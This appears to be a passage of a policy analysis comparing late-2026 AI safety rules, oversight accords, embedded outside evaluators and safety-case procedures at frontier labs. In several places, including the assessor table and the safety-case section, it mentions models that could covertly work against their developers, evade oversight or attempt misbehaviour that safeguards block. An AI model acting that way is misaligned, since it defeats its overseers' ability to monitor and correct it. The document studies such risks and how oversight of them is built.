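California's SB 53 sets fixed deadlines, but it mostly enforces rules that companies write for themselves, including their own thresholds and safeguards. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change to it within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

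The fines apply to promises in the published framework, so a company has a reason to promise less there. When OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May, it acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The compliance document covers models released outside the company, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. A lawmaker could remove the incentive to promise less by requiring a minimum set of safeguards, though the minimum would then need regular revision.

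Courts may impose heavier penalties than SB 53's fines. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This ban was a standard in Kaplow's sense and would have let a court judge the release itself. The final law instead requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents.

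Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which are only as demanding as the text auditors check against. An auditor can easily check whether a company can stop its models within 35 seconds, but has little to check when the company promises to act "as appropriate".

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine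 frontier models before release.

Auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

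The accord therefore specifies who should check but leaves nearly everything else open, including what happens if the auditors find a problem, and it carries no penalty. It says that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually give the auditors firmer criteria to apply.

### Evaluators inside the companies

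Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators, but on quite different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators work on more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

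Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that promise.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
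| **Goodfire** | Studying the inside of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| **METR** | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| **Transluce** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The four questions are good, and Apollo can publish unfavorable findings. But thezvi notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and he regards checking this as an evaluator's main job. To check it, an evaluator needs to see ordinary decisions, including those the company did not think to mention.

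These evaluators gather independent evidence, which an outside judge would need in the delegation model, but none of them can stop a release. Their main sanction is publicity. A presumptive rule would give their findings more force, because a company without a favorable report would have to delay the release.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has gone further in changing its own procedure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational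 north star". By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's safety rules for training runs. The training team must make a safety case that covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

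The automatic pause is a very clear rule. The situation recurs, the decision does not require late evidence, and an unanswered alert is a bad reason to continue. Deciding whether the safety case is convincing still requires judgment. The requirement is a presumptive rule in form, because the team that wants to train bears the burden of proof, but OpenAI has not said how strong the proof must be.

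Adding vetoes stops more dangerous runs but also more safe ones. Suppose each of three leaders would independently stop 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Together they would stop 99% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones. But the leaders read the same document and work for the same company, so a third veto adds less protection than it would if their judgments were independent. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff, partly to avoid concentrating it at one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

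OpenAI now wants something similar for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's proposal, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared capability limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Common limits would reduce developers' fear of losing ground to rivals, but the proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what would count as passing the first check.

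The table compares these arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Fixed | Judged | By whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Duties to test, reduce risk and report | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Developer, then the Commission | Large fines, restriction or recall |
| **California SB 53** | Publishing and following a framework, reporting deadlines | Thresholds and safeguards | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
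| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same, with 72-hour reports | Thresholds and safeguards | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, from January 2027 |
| **White House accord** | Four layers of control | Whether controls work as intended | Company team, outside auditor, board committee | None |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Access and publication rights | Risks, incidents and practices | METR | Publicity |
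| **OpenAI's assessors** | Scope, access and publication terms | Particular questions about alignment and safeguards | Four outside organizations | Publicity, within limits |
| **OpenAI's safety cases** | Written case, dissent, automatic pause | Whether the case is convincing | Senior leaders | Veto on a training run |

### Delay

OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow down releases. In the hypothetical example, releasing a safe model only to vetted customers lowers the payoff by 0.4 over the model's life. If that life is twelve months, each month of waiting lowers it by about 0.03. That loss is small when the chance of danger is 30%. But if the chance is only one in 1,000, even a perfect test would raise the payoff by just 0.02 on average, which is less than the loss from waiting a month.

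A presumptive rule therefore needs a quick way to exempt models that are clearly weaker than ones already assessed. The exemption should depend on a comparison that an outsider can check, since a developer in a hurry will be inclined to call its model weaker. Delay is also harder on a company that is behind than on one with a strong model already on sale, so the company that is behind is more likely to look for exceptions.

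### Capture of the outside judge

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its report without anyone asking it to.

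Money can cause the same problem. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence. But an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

An honest evaluator can also learn too little. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing secrets to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate before talking to an evaluator. Mint also reports that OpenAI redacted some of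 METR's findings from an earlier pilot.

It would help if somebody other than the developer chose and paid the evaluators, perhaps from a fund that all developers paid into. Long fixed terms would make evaluators less anxious about their next contract, but would also give their staff more time to become friendly with the people they assess. Rotating some of the staff would reduce that risk, though the team would lose people who know the systems well.

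### Exceptions that become routine

Exceptions can ruin a presumptive rule while it is still in force. In the earlier example of a test worth 0.61, half the flagged models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, so exceptions are worthwhile only if safe flagged models are more than 20 times as likely as dangerous ones to get them.

If reviewers grant exceptions to 80% of the flagged safe models and 2% of the flagged dangerous ones, the exceptions add 0.036 per model to the rule's value. If the reviewers are slightly more lenient and grant exceptions to 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones, the exceptions subtract 0.099, even though the share of flagged models that get one rises only from 41% to 50%. If every flagged model gets an exception, the rule is worth −1.1, the same as releasing every model untested.

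To tell whether reviewers are granting too many exceptions, somebody therefore has to not only count them but also follow up the models that got them and compare what happened with the reasons the reviewers gave. An exception should apply to one model and expire when a successor replaces it, so that nobody can carry it forward as NASA's managers did with the O-ring waiver. Once reviewers have granted an exception three times on the same grounds, the case is no longer unusual, and the company should have to either write the exception into the rule, through the full revision procedure, or stop granting it.
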